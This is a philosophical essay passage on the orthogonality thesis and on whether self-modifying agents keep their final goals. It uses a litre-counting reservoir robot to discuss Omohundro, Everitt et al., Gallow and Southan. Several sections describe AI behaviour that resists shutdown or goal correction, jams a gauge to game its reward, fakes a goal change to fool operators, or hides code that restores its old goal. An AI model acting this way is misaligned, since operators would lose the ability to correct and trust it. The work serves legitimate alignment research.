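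The reply doesn't depend on a superintelligent machine taking "better" to mean "leads to more wins", which is hard to believe when nobody else uses the word that way. The reservoir robot can use the word as we do, agree that it would be better to stop, and keep pumping because it chooses actions by how many litres result.

Müller and Cannon's observations about humans show that a general intelligence can revise its goals. To refute the orthogonality thesis, they would have to show that every highly intelligent agent must do so, since the thesis requires only that some such agent would keep its goal. The people in their examples also have a wider goal from the start. The general wanted to win the war before she gave up the battle, and the adult already cared whether the child was having fun. The litre-counting robot has no such wider goal. Häggström suggests that human flexibility about goals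 may come from confusion about what we want. That seems unfair to people who change their minds for good reasons, but he is right that flexibility is not by itself a sign of intelligence.

One could define general intelligence to include responding to good reasons for having a goal. The litre-counter would then not be generally intelligent, however well it planned. But as Yudkowsky points out, such a definition doesn't change what a machine can do. The operators would have just as much trouble switching the litre-counter off.

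### Discovering moral facts and being moved by them

So far the disagreement has been over whether an agent's reflection can draw on a standard that doesn't come from its own goal. Moral realists think such a standard exists, because they hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants. Some of them argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover these truths as it would discover other abstract truths. For example, a machine that could outwit all of humanity would surely know calculus. Evolution shaped our brains for survival and reproduction, but we have also used them to prove theorems that help with neither. If general reasoning can discover truths so unrelated to its original use, perhaps it can also discover truths about value.

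But the robot needs mathematics to pump water. If it gets its calculations wrong, its pipes will burst and it will store less, whereas if it is wrong about what is worth wanting, it will store just as much, provided it can still predict what people will do. Its preference for more litres is also coherent, so it won't run into a contradiction. A realist might answer that we learn about value by insight, and that anyone who really understands pain can see that it is bad. The question is then whether every good planner must have this kind of insight. Bostrom thinks an agent could be excellent at instrumental reasoning while lacking some faculty it would need to grasp moral facts fully.

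Even if the robot discovers that it ought to stop, it will stop only if the discovery motivates it. On Hume's view, no belief can motivate an agent without a desire. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong. A belief about value might provide some motivation by itself, but a strong enough desire for water could outweigh it. Or a machine might work so differently from us that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires. A realist can insist that a fully rational agent would act on the belief, but the orthogonality thesis is about intelligence rather than rationality.

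Many philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Yudkowsky sees no conflict between this and the orthogonality thesis, since a machine that isn't motivated to do what is right may not make such judgments. The thesis does conflict with the stronger claim that any being that understands what is right must be motivated to do it. A defender of that claim could say that the unmotivated machine doesn't truly understand what is right, but it is unclear what ability the machine would lack, since it might still predict everything that people say and do about morality.

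Häggström lists three claims that would all have to be true for morality to protect us from a superintelligent paperclip maximiser: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and any such agent that learns it will act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave the first claim an even chance, and each later claim an even chance if the earlier ones were true, would give the combination a one in eight chance.

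Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but admits that most of his case against Müller and Cannon would fail if it were true. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't look beyond its narrow view and switch to a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal could never have been simply to maximise paperclips, and must have been something like maximising paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. He concedes that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent AI can have a stable goal of maximising paperclips, which is part of what the Tall Order would rule out.

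Even if the Tall Order is true, our robot might not stop. Morality presumably forbids turning people into paperclips, but it may permit a solar-powered robot to keep topping up a reservoir nobody needs. A realist who predicts that the robot would stop must also believe that there are facts about which harmless activities are worth pursuing, and that these facts too motivate every intelligent agent.

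### Goals that shift as intelligence grows

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor questions whether an agent's goals and intelligence can vary independently. She rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and what she calls diagonality, the claim that final goals converge as intelligence increases. In her view, intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants, but agents also don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that thought doesn't change.

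One of her arguments is that a utility function has to refer to things the agent takes to exist, and more intelligent agents revise their ideas of what exists. Suppose our robot's function counts water "in the reservoir", and the robot discovers that the reservoir is continuous with a vast body of water in the porous rock beneath it. If the water in the rock counts, there may be no point in pumping river water that would have soaked into the rock anyway. If it doesn't, the robot has to decide where in the wet rock the reservoir ends. The engineers never thought about this, so their function doesn't settle it. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to carry an old utility function over to new concepts, and suspects that any translation will distort it.

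She also argues from the axioms of expected-utility theory. In a complex world, maximising expected utility takes more computation than any real agent can perform. Less intelligent agents will therefore tend to have inconsistent preferences, and more intelligent ones will tend to become more consistent to avoid money pumps. A robot with circular preferences among water levels would have to give up at least one of those preferences, so its values would change as it became more intelligent. The litre-counter is already consistent, so it would not have to change its values.

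Another argument is that we can often redescribe a difference in values as a difference in beliefs. Suppose the river is equally likely to be high or low tomorrow, and the robot can use either of two intakes.

| | River high | River low | Expected litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper intake | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| Lower intake | 300 | 400 | 350 |

The robot chooses the upper intake. A second robot thinks the river is twice as likely to be high as low, but values a litre half as much when the river is high. It values the upper intake at 2/3 × 300 + 1/3 × 200, or about 267, and the lower intake at 2/3 × 150 + 1/3 × 400, or about 233. Both figures are two-thirds of the first robot's, as they would be for any other option, so the two robots always make the same choices. Since intelligence affects what agents believe, Taylor infers that it is likely to affect their values too. She thinks this argument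 is weaker than the one from the axioms, and it is also less of a problem for the litre-counter, because we know which function its engineers wrote.

These arguments count mainly against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. In the discussion below the essay, one commenter objects that an agent of any intelligence could still pursue any coherent utility function whose concepts closely match reality. Taylor's rough reason for rejecting diagonality is that things like paperclip maximisers seem possible, which is close to accepting the weak form. But elsewhere in the discussion she calls intelligence and values "probably nearly Diagonal" and says it is unclear what she means by "nearly", so it is hard to tell how much she thinks a very intelligent agent's goals could vary.

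She denies that her view shows moral realists to be right, or that superintelligent machines would be good. The changes she describes also have little to do with whether a goal has lost its point. The robot with the porous reservoir might stop pumping because of what it had learned about the rock, but it would have stopped even if people in the town had still needed the water.

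## Would a self-modifying agent replace the goal?

Suppose the litre-counting robot can edit its own code. It could replace the utility function its engineers wrote with another, perhaps one that counts residents supplied, and then stop filling a reservoir for an empty town. By Häggström's reasoning about the paperclip maximiser, the robot would compare how many litres would result from each function, and would usually keep the one it has.

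### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all AI systems that can improve themselves will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

The argument starts from the high stakes of self-modification. A better way of forecasting the river will help the robot store more water every day from then on, but a subtle change to its goal may make it store less. A robot that can predict the effects of its actions will therefore reject most changes to its goal, because they would lead to fewer litres. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture about the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that would go from protecting books to destroying them if an arsonist talked it into wanting to burn them.

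In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He doesn't want anyone to die, and he knows that if he took the pill he would go on to kill, so he refuses it. He might be glad afterwards if he did take it, but that doesn't count in the pill's favour, because he has to decide while he still hates killing.

The argument doesn't depend on killing being wrong. Gandhi's refusal looks wise because most of us share his view of killing, but a contented murderer would have the same reason to refuse a pill that made him gentle. Likewise, the litre-counting robot has a reason to refuse an edit that would make it care about residents, even if everyone else would consider the edit an improvement.

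An agent may resist a new goal even if it gets to keep the old one. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) describes a robot built to play chess that would resist being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to study their own goals closely. Engineers may have buried a goal in a complicated program, and the system needs to state it clearly so that edits by future versions stay consistent with it. The purpose of this reflection is to protect the goal, not to assess it.

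### Three ways of evaluating an edit

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and looked for the conditions under which it fails. In one of their models, every action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, such as pumping, and it also selects the utility function it will have at the next step. It can leave itself alone by selecting the function it already has. (In another model the agent selects its next policy directly, with mostly similar results.)

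Everitt and colleagues deliberately let the agent install any utility function at any time, which is more freedom than a real machine would have. If an agent with unlimited access to its own goals would leave them intact, then one with less access should too.

The agent's utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores, giving later steps less weight. The paper defines three agents, which differ in whether they score the future with their current utility function or the one they will have then, and in whether they foresee that a different function will make them act differently.

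- The realistic agent scores the future by its present function and foresees that its changed self will act differently.
- The ignorant agent also scores the future by its present function, but it predicts that it will go on acting as it now plans to, whatever it does to itself.
- The hedonistic agent scores the future by whatever function it will have by then. In the main definition it doesn't foresee any change in its behaviour, but the result about it holds either way.

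Consider a case with two days. Let $u$ be the robot's present function and $u'$ the function it installs on the first day. Write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for what happens on the two days, and $\gamma$ for the weight of the second day relative to the first. The three agents value the installation as follows:

$$V_{\text{realistic}} = E[u(d_1)] + \gamma\,E[u(d_2) \mid \text{new plan}]$$

$$V_{\text{ignorant}} = E[u(d_1)] + \gamma\,E[u(d_2) \mid \text{old plan}]$$

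$$V_{\text{hedonistic}} = E[u'(d_1)] + \gamma\,E[u'(d_2)]$$

The new plan is what the robot will do on day two with $u'$ installed, and the old plan is what it would have done with $u$.

Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. Each day, an attempt to fill the reservoir succeeds with probability 0.8. The robot's present function gives a successful day a score of 1 and any other day a score of 0. On day one the robot tries to fill the reservoir, and it can also replace its function with one that gives every day a score of 1. A robot with that function has no reason to pump, so suppose it idles on day two.

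| Agent | Keep the function | Install "always 1" | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.8 | Keeps it |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | Either |
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | Installs "always 1" |

The hedonistic agent gets 1 even for the first day because, under Everitt and colleagues' definition, the new function already applies to the step on which the agent installs it. If the new function applied only from day two, the total would be 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, which is still more than 1.52.

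The three agents value the edit differently, but its effect on the reservoir is the same for all of them. Any robot that installs "always 1" has an expected score of 0.8 by the original function. The ignorant robot forecasts 1.52 because it wrongly expects to pump on a day when it will be idle.

### The three theorems

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result about each agent, without the restriction to two days.

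By their Theorem 14, a hedonistic agent can do no better than to install "always 1" at every step, because that policy scores the maximum of 1 each time. With a discount of $\gamma$ and no final day, its total is $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma$ = 0.9 that is 10, while a robot that tries to fill the reservoir every day can expect 8.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that plays chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, and the command makes its utility function return 1 for everything. Afterwards it has no reason to play well. In the worst case, its only goals are to survive and to stop anyone from restoring the old function, which could make it hard to control. In a milder case, it is indifferent to being switched off. They leave open when each case would occur.

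According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent is indifferent between any two policies that differ only in an edit the agent makes to itself. It values a policy using its present utility function and its forecast of its own actions, and the edit changes neither. So the agent may make the edit or not, just as it could choose either option in the table. The danger is that a robot of this kind could accidentally wreck its own circuits because it doesn't realise it will need them tomorrow.

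Theorem 16 supports Omohundro. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then whatever edits it makes to itself, each later action will be as good, by its original utility function, as the one its original policy would have chosen.

The proof goes one day at a time. Suppose the robot acts optimally on day one but installs a function that would lead it to make a worse choice on day two after some observation, such as seeing the river low. The model assumes that the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so the edit lowers the expected score. The robot would have done better to keep its old policy, which contradicts the assumption that it acted optimally on day one. The same reasoning extends the result from day two to day three, and so on.

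The theorem allows the robot to install faster code, or even a different utility function, as long as it will act just as well as judged by the old one. The theorem also covers only the situations the robot reaches, so an edited robot might be disposed to behave badly in situations that its choices will never bring about.

Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, so it offers little reassurance. Their theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, including one that breaks ties at random.

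"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" acknowledges that it is nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since they are defined as maximising it. The theorems are more useful for showing that Omohundro's argument requires an agent to foresee how its edits will affect its behaviour and to judge the results by its current utility function. The paper warns that an agent built to maximise its score at each step, as in reinforcement learning (training by reward), may not meet the second condition.

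The realistic agent calculates expected utility in the usual way, treating an edit to itself as one more act with consequences. Theorem 16 predicts what such an agent will do, but not whether it would be irrational for an agent to abandon its goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it would not be.

### The evacuation makes no difference

None of these calculations depends on whether anyone needs the water. If the authorities evacuate the town before the first day, filling still succeeds with probability 0.8 and scores 1, and all the figures in the table stay the same.

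A sensible replacement function for the realistic robot in the evacuated town would count residents supplied and subtract a little for running the pump, so a robot with this function would stop when nobody is there. Installing it is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.8 to the robot, the same as installing "always 1". An operator would call the first edit a correction and the second a delusion, but the robot values them equally because both leave the pump idle on day two.

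It would not help much to make the offer earlier. Suppose the town is still full on the first day, and let $q$ be the probability that everyone will have left by the second. Then switching to the function that counts residents is worth

$$0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times (1 - q) = 1.52 - 0.72q$$

With $q$ = 0.01, that is 1.5128, so the robot would lose very little by making the edit, but it would still decline. It would be indifferent only if it were certain that the residents would stay.

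The hedonistic robot gives up counting litres, but it would do so just as readily in a town full of thirsty people. The ignorant robot might keep or give up the goal in either town. The three agents treat their goals differently, but none of them responds to whether its goal has a point.

The robot that counts litres only while somebody lives in the town doesn't need to change its utility function to stop pumping once the town is empty. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* makes a similar point about an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the agent finds a proof, it acts differently, but its utility function can stay the same.

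### Faking the gauge

A robot may also appear to have given up its goal when it has only found an easier way to achieve it. If the engineers wrote a function that scores the reading on the water gauge, the robot could jam the gauge at "full" and leave the pump off for good.

Omohundro discusses this question using the example of a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility function scores the number in the register, the robot can increase that number directly instead of playing chess. People call this wireheading and compare it to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refused food. Omohundro thinks a robot would avoid wireheading if its utility function referred to what we want to happen in the world.

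Theorem 16 doesn't rule out wireheading. Everitt and colleagues note that, under the theorem, a realistic chess program wouldn't rewrite its utility function but might still tamper with the software that reports who won.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* argues that wireheading is not a change of goal. If a robot jams its gauge, its goal was a high reading all along, and we were wrong to think otherwise. Such a robot would jam the gauge as soon as it could, even while the town still needed water, so finding the gauge jammed after the evacuation would not show that the robot had recognized the water was useless.

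### When changing the goal serves the goal

The robot has a reason to keep its goal only because keeping it will help the robot store more water. This reason is instrumental, so it disappears if the robot would store more water by changing its goal.

Omohundro lists three situations in which an agent might replace its utility function, all of which arise because the function is physically stored. First, a utility function might refer to itself. If a robot wanted the function in its memory to have the value zero for as long as possible, its best move would be to overwrite that function. A less contrived example is a person who wants, for its own sake, to care more about other people. Second, storing a complicated function takes up memory, which matters to agents with little of it.

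The third situation, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, involves other agents. Suppose the robot adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and shows the new function to anyone who might attack the reservoir. Taking revenge would waste water, so the original robot would not have done it, and attackers would have known that. The edited robot would take revenge. If attackers believe this and stay away, the robot never has to spend water on revenge, and it stores more than it would have without the edit.

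Häggström describes a more drastic case, in which a paperclip maximiser is captured by a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximiser's source code. The captor orders the maximiser to adopt the same goal. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will make and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser rewrites its goal because obeying leads to more paperclips.

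The agent gives in to the threat whether it follows causal or evidential decision theory. But Häggström notes that the threat doesn't seem to work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach. Part of the motivation for that theory is that an agent might protect itself from blackmail by being the kind that doesn't give in.

The maximiser in this story abandoned paperclips for a goal that most of us think is much more worthwhile, but the worth of ecosystems played no part in its decision. It would have adopted the goal of building sandcastles if the captor had wanted that and offered the same heap.

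### Promises that only a changed agent would keep

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* examines the third situation in detail. In its opening story, a paperclip maximiser expects its programmers to turn it off because they don't trust it. It considers promising to look after them, but the programmers can work out that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it no longer had to fear being turned off. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. This is a good choice by its original function, because it could make no paperclips if it were turned off.

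The litre-counting robot could be in the same position. Say its operators will cut the power for good unless they can trust it to send half the water to the residents' camp. Water in the camp is worth nothing to the robot, so they don't believe its promises. If it keeps its function, it will store no more water. If it instead installs a function that counts either the litres in the reservoir or the litres sent to the camp, whichever is smaller, it will do best by dividing the water equally, and the operators will leave the power on. Out of an expected 900,000 litres a day, 450,000 will then go into the reservoir. By the original function, 450,000 is better than 0, so a realistic robot makes the edit.

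The paper gives three conditions that should account for most cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function:

- It expects to do better, as measured by the old function, if it makes the change.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can observe its utility function, at least in part.

An AI that rapidly became the most powerful agent around would fail the second condition, so it would probably keep its original goal.

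Theorem 16 doesn't apply to these cases because they break its assumptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes next depends only on what it does in the world, not on its edits. In the robot's bargain, the operators look at the new function and leave the power on because of it. Omohundro's self-referring function breaks a second assumption, that utility doesn't depend on the edits.

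The robot would do even better if it could fool the operators into thinking it had changed, because it would then keep the power and all 900,000 litres. The operators know this, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake, and the robot may have to make its code easier to read. It could also hide a program that would restore the old function once the operators had stopped checking. The changed robot wouldn't want the old function restored, so it might spend effort searching its own memory for programs its earlier self had hidden.

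A clever agent would not necessarily make itself honest, either. In one of the paper's examples, an AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knew it was strong would leave, one who knew it was weak would destroy it, and one who couldn't tell would only raid the fields. If the AI cannot lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements and always raids the fields. Suppose the AI loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. An AI that cannot lie then loses 50 on average, while one known to be able to lie loses only 20.

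In the strangest example, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies visibly gives itself a horror of green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, so the universe ends up with more paperclips, which is what the maximiser originally wanted.

### Losing the original goal by stages

Even if an agent approves each change by the goal it has at the time, it can end up working against the goal it started with. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance. To make it binding, both adopt a utility function that weights the two products equally. Then they meet a third AI, which loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. By their new function, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating would outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser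 now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

The agent could have prevented this by including a clause in its first change to refuse any later change that was worse by its original function. But its allies would then have trusted it less, because they need to know that it won't abandon thumbtacks as soon as doing so would produce more paperclips.

The paper argues that fierce competition could erode almost any goal. In its scenario, many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and the competitors don't agree to limit the contest. Each AI can give some fraction $p$ of its utility function's weight to influencing others, for example by being a reliable ally. If a higher $p$ brings more resources, any AI that keeps $p$ lower than its rivals do will die, and $p$ will approach 1 among the survivors, which might all end up with nearly the same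 utility function. The argument depends on many assumptions, and the paper concedes that the AIs might coordinate and keep more of their original goals.

The paper presents these cases as counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis, because a more intelligent agent understands game theory better and so will change its goal in different ways than a less intelligent one would. The weak form of the thesis says that for nearly any combination of intelligence and final goal, there is some environment in which the two can go together. The strong form says that they can go together in any environment. Yudkowsky uses "strong form" for a different claim, about whether an agent's goal makes it less efficient. The counterexamples depend on powerful rivals, so they count only against the strong form. Häggström (2020), who wrote the paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, notes that its published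 title refers to the strong orthogonality thesis.

The weak form seems to capture Bostrom's thesis well enough, and an intelligent litre-counter with no rivals would still have no reason to change its goal. The counterexamples count more against the prediction that intelligent agents will generally keep their goals. But they don't support the hope that such agents will drop pointless goals, because the pressure to change comes from whoever can help or harm the agent, and it would be just as strong if the goal were a good one.

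### How strong is the tendency to keep a goal?

These examples begin with a particular goal, such as paperclips or litres. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how often an agent would want to keep its goal if we knew nothing about what the goal was. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. No outcome is more likely than any other to please her, and knowing how much she wants one outcome doesn't help us predict how much she wants another.

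In his simplest case, Sia will choose between two prizes, $a$ and $b$. Before that, she can keep her present desires or adopt new ones that would make her choose $a$. Suppose first that she cares only about which prize she gets. If she prefers $a$, the change makes no difference to her. If she prefers $b$, the change would make her lose the prize she wants. So changing her desires never helps her and makes her worse off half the time.

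Sia might also care about the change itself. She then has three outcomes to compare: getting $a$ with her old desires, getting $b$ with her old desires, and getting $a$ with the new ones. If she keeps her desires, she can have whichever of the first two she prefers. If she changes them, she gets the third. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep them. If we draw all three values from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, so she keeps her desires two times out of three. With nine prizes instead of two, and new desires that still lead to just one of them, she would keep them nine times out of ten. This is because with her present desires she will choose the prize she now ranks highest, which she probably wouldn't do with new ones.

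Treating the three values as independent is unrealistic, because an agent that likes a prize will probably like it about as much after a change of desires as before. In this case, that correlation strengthens the tendency to keep one's desires. Suppose Sia cares a great deal about the prize and only slightly about the change. Half the time she prefers $b$ and keeps her desires. The other half she prefers $a$, and is as likely to favour the change as to oppose it. So she keeps her desires three times out of four.

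An agent can sometimes serve its current goal better by letting that goal change, and such cases are easy to construct. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to push the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pushing the left button will make her want only to push the right one, and pushing the right one will change her back. If she insisted on keeping her goal, she could never push the left button.

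Gallow thinks that in a great many decisions, an agent is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. He doesn't claim that keeping them is more likely overall, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face. He uses "bias" to mean only that a choice is more likely than it would be if all the options were equally likely. He finds no comparable bias towards acquiring resources or surviving, which are also on Omohundro's list of drives, and he calls preserving one's desires the most plausible of the tendencies that Bostrom proposed.

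We also shouldn't expect the goals of real machines to be random draws. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument, but says it is fair to object that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. When we know an agent's goal, we can calculate its preference directly. The litre-counting robot prefers keeping its function, 1.52 against 0.8, and this result doesn't depend on random sampling.

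In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow distinguishes not wanting one's desires changed from wanting to retain them. If Sia dies, she hasn't retained her desires, but she hasn't changed them either. The bias he found therefore gives an agent no particular reason to resist being switched off. The litre-counting robot does have such a reason, because it stores no water while the power is off.

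## Is it irrational to let a final goal go?

An agent that lets a final goal go might not be making a mistake, even if most agents would keep theirs. Southan, Ward and Semler defend such an agent in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue against one part of the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that we can expect a superintelligent machine, whatever its final goal, to pursue certain instrumental goals that are useful for almost anything. Bostrom and Omohundro both include keeping one's present final goal among these instrumental goals.

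### The timing problem

Means-rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the ends it has. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that dropping an end doesn't violate this requirement, because the agent no longer has that end when it stops taking the means to it.

In one example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines cake from a friend. A critic restates her goal as minimising the number of times she turns cake down, so that dropping it leads to one failure and keeping it leads to none. Southan counts no failures either way. The goal is no longer Ronya's when she declines the cake, so in his terms she fails by "the goal" but not by "her goal".

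In another example, slightly simplified here, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that she will lose this aim overnight, and so never finish, unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, and she does no painting. According to Southan, Ward and Semler, she is never irrational.

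The claim is more modest than it may sound. In an online discussion of the paper, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and so is usually a rational thing to do. He denies only that instrumental rationality forbids dropping it. Nor does he predict that machines will drop their goals. (He also says that the title is a relic of an earlier version, and that timing turned out not to be the real issue.)

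An agent may have other reasons to keep a goal. Gandhi's belief that killing is wrong may give him a reason to refuse the pill that would make him want to kill. If the last person on Earth is happier with consistent values, she makes a mistake about her own good by giving them up. Southan sets such reasons aside because the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to apply to agents without well-being, and to hold whether or not there are moral facts.

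### The moment of choice

The obvious objection is that, whatever we say about Marian on the second day, she is irrational on the afternoon of the first, when she decides not to keep her aim. She still wants the wall to be blue then, and she knows that it won't be unless she presses the button. Keeping her aim is a necessary means to achieving it, and she decides not to take that means.

Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They accept that an agent normally violates means-rationality by ensuring now that it will later lack the means to its goal. If Marian threw her only brush into a river, for example, she would wake up wanting to paint but unable to. But they make an exception when the means she gives up is the goal itself, because she will then have no such goal to fail at.

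One critic answers that a person is means-irrational because she omits the means to her goal, not because she fails to achieve it. This seems right about ordinary cases. Suppose Marian wants her wall painted blue but can't be bothered to buy paint, and a neighbour paints it blue as a surprise. She gets what she wanted, but it was still irrational of her not to buy the paint. If she instead buys the paint and a week of rain ruins the job, she fails without having been irrational.

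Wills make the reply harder to defend. A woman might want her sister to inherit her house, know that this will happen only if she signs a will, and never get round to signing one. By the time the house goes to somebody else, she is dead and has no goals. She never fails to achieve a goal while she has it, yet she has plainly neglected the means to her end. Southan, Ward and Semler could say that their exception covers only goals, and a signature is not a goal. But their reason for the exception, that the agent won't have the goal when things go wrong, applies to the will as well, so they would need some other reason for treating goals as special.

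### Does the argument fit only short-sighted agents?

Other critics think the argument works only for an agent that hardly looks ahead. One of them imagines a paperclip maker with two possible actions. Both produce ten paperclips, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. If the agent counts only the paperclips from its next action, it is indifferent between the two. If it also counts later paperclips, even just those from the step after, it avoids the change, because afterwards it would make cakes instead.

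(Being short-sighted in this sense differs from what *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning* calls myopic planning, which is planning ahead without really thinking ahead. If Marian planned like that, she might never form the belief that she needed the button, and we could hardly blame her for leaving it alone.)

Southan replies that how far the agent looks ahead is irrelevant. An agent can consider the whole future, and even judge it by the goal it has now, while recognising that it won't have that goal later and treating failure at that goal as unimportant from then on. He also denies that his agent uses its new goal to judge the future. He says that dropping a goal doesn't dissatisfy anything, but need not satisfy anything either.

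This reply is hard to turn into a utility function. Suppose that if Marian presses the button, she has a 0.9 probability of finishing the wall and a 0.1 probability of being stopped by rain. She could count at least three things.

| What Marian counts | Press | Don't press | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the wall painted on day one | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| Chance of a blue wall | 0.9 | 0 | Press |
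| Chance of failing at a goal she still has | 0.1 | 0 | Don't press |

The short-sighted agent counts what happens on day one, and the critics think Marian should count the chance of a blue wall. Southan claims only that dropping a goal is permissible. His remarks may suggest that she should count failures at goals she still has, but that would go further than his claim, because an agent that wanted to avoid such failures would have a positive reason to drop any goal it might fail to achieve.

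For expected-utility theory to permit both options, they have to tie. Let Marian assign 1 to a blue wall, 0 to failing while she still wants one, and some number $k$ to a future in which she has lost the aim. Then

$$EU(\text{press}) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9, \qquad EU(\text{don't press}) = k$$

If $k$ is 0, losing the aim is as bad as failing at it, and she should press the button. If $k$ is 1, losing the aim is as good as success, and she should not press it. She may do either only if $k$ is exactly 0.9. If a worse forecast lowers her chance of finishing to 0.8, the tie disappears unless $k$ also falls to 0.8. So a complete set of preferences will nearly always imply either that she ought to keep the aim or that she ought to let it go.

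The permission is easier to explain if we drop the assumption that preferences are complete. Marian may have no view about how no longer having her aim compares with failing or succeeding at it. Then neither keeping the aim nor dropping it is worse by her standards, so she may do either. Since completeness is open to doubt, this is a reasonable defence of Southan's position. But it doesn't apply to the litre-counting robot, whose preferences are complete.

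### Intentions and standing rankings

Part of the dispute is therefore about what a goal is. For Southan it is something an agent intends, and we drop intentions all the time. Someone who plans to cook a curry tomorrow but then stops wanting one loses nothing by dropping the plan. His critics mean something closer to a utility function, which ranks all futures, including those in which the agent has changed. If Marian's goal is such a ranking, it applies to the second day whatever she wants by then.

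A commenter on the online post *to what degree do we have goals* suggests separating two kinds of wanting by asking whether you would press a button that erased the desire. The commenter would refuse to erase a desire for peace on earth, but someone who "wanted" heroin might gladly erase that desire and consider the problem solved. We can represent both people with utility functions. For the person who wants peace, war is bad whether or not she still minds it. For the addict, the utility might be −1 for wanting heroin and lacking it, and 0 for either having it or not wanting it.

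One could object that the addict's final goal is relief from the craving, not heroin, and that the button provides this relief. Another critic of Southan doubts that anything counts as a goal if the agent doesn't care whether it comes about. He says that if he told his boss he had a goal of finishing a report, but had no desire to finish it, that would be more of a lie than a goal.

Southan agrees that he needs to say more about this. He thinks an agent could pursue something for its own sake without any reason to keep wanting it. Since we don't know what a superintelligent machine would be like, he would rather not assume that it cares about things the way people do.

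What counts as serving a goal also depends on how a goal is defined. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it is to promote a goal, and considers probabilistic accounts among others. Pressing the button promotes Marian's goal if promoting it means making a blue wall more likely, but may not if it means making her more likely to succeed at whatever she is pursuing at the time. Gallow found that an agent with random desires tends to keep them, but his agent compares prizes by the desires it has now, so his result can't show which account of goals is right.

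One of Southan's critics eventually suggests that the disagreement is mainly about which machines people will build. He expects those machines to judge the future by their present goals, because humans roughly do so and nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that don't. Southan finds this plausible but points out that it is narrower than Omohundro and Bostrom's claim, which was meant to cover even a superintelligence quite unlike anything we know.

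### Take the means or give up the end

Philosophers also disagree about what means-end rationality requires of someone who has an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* uses the example of someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If the requirement has narrow scope, rationality requires him to intend the killing simply because he has that intention and belief. Many people find this hard to accept. One response to such cases, found in Raz's *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, is that a murderer can't create a reason to poison his victim just by making it his goal to kill him.

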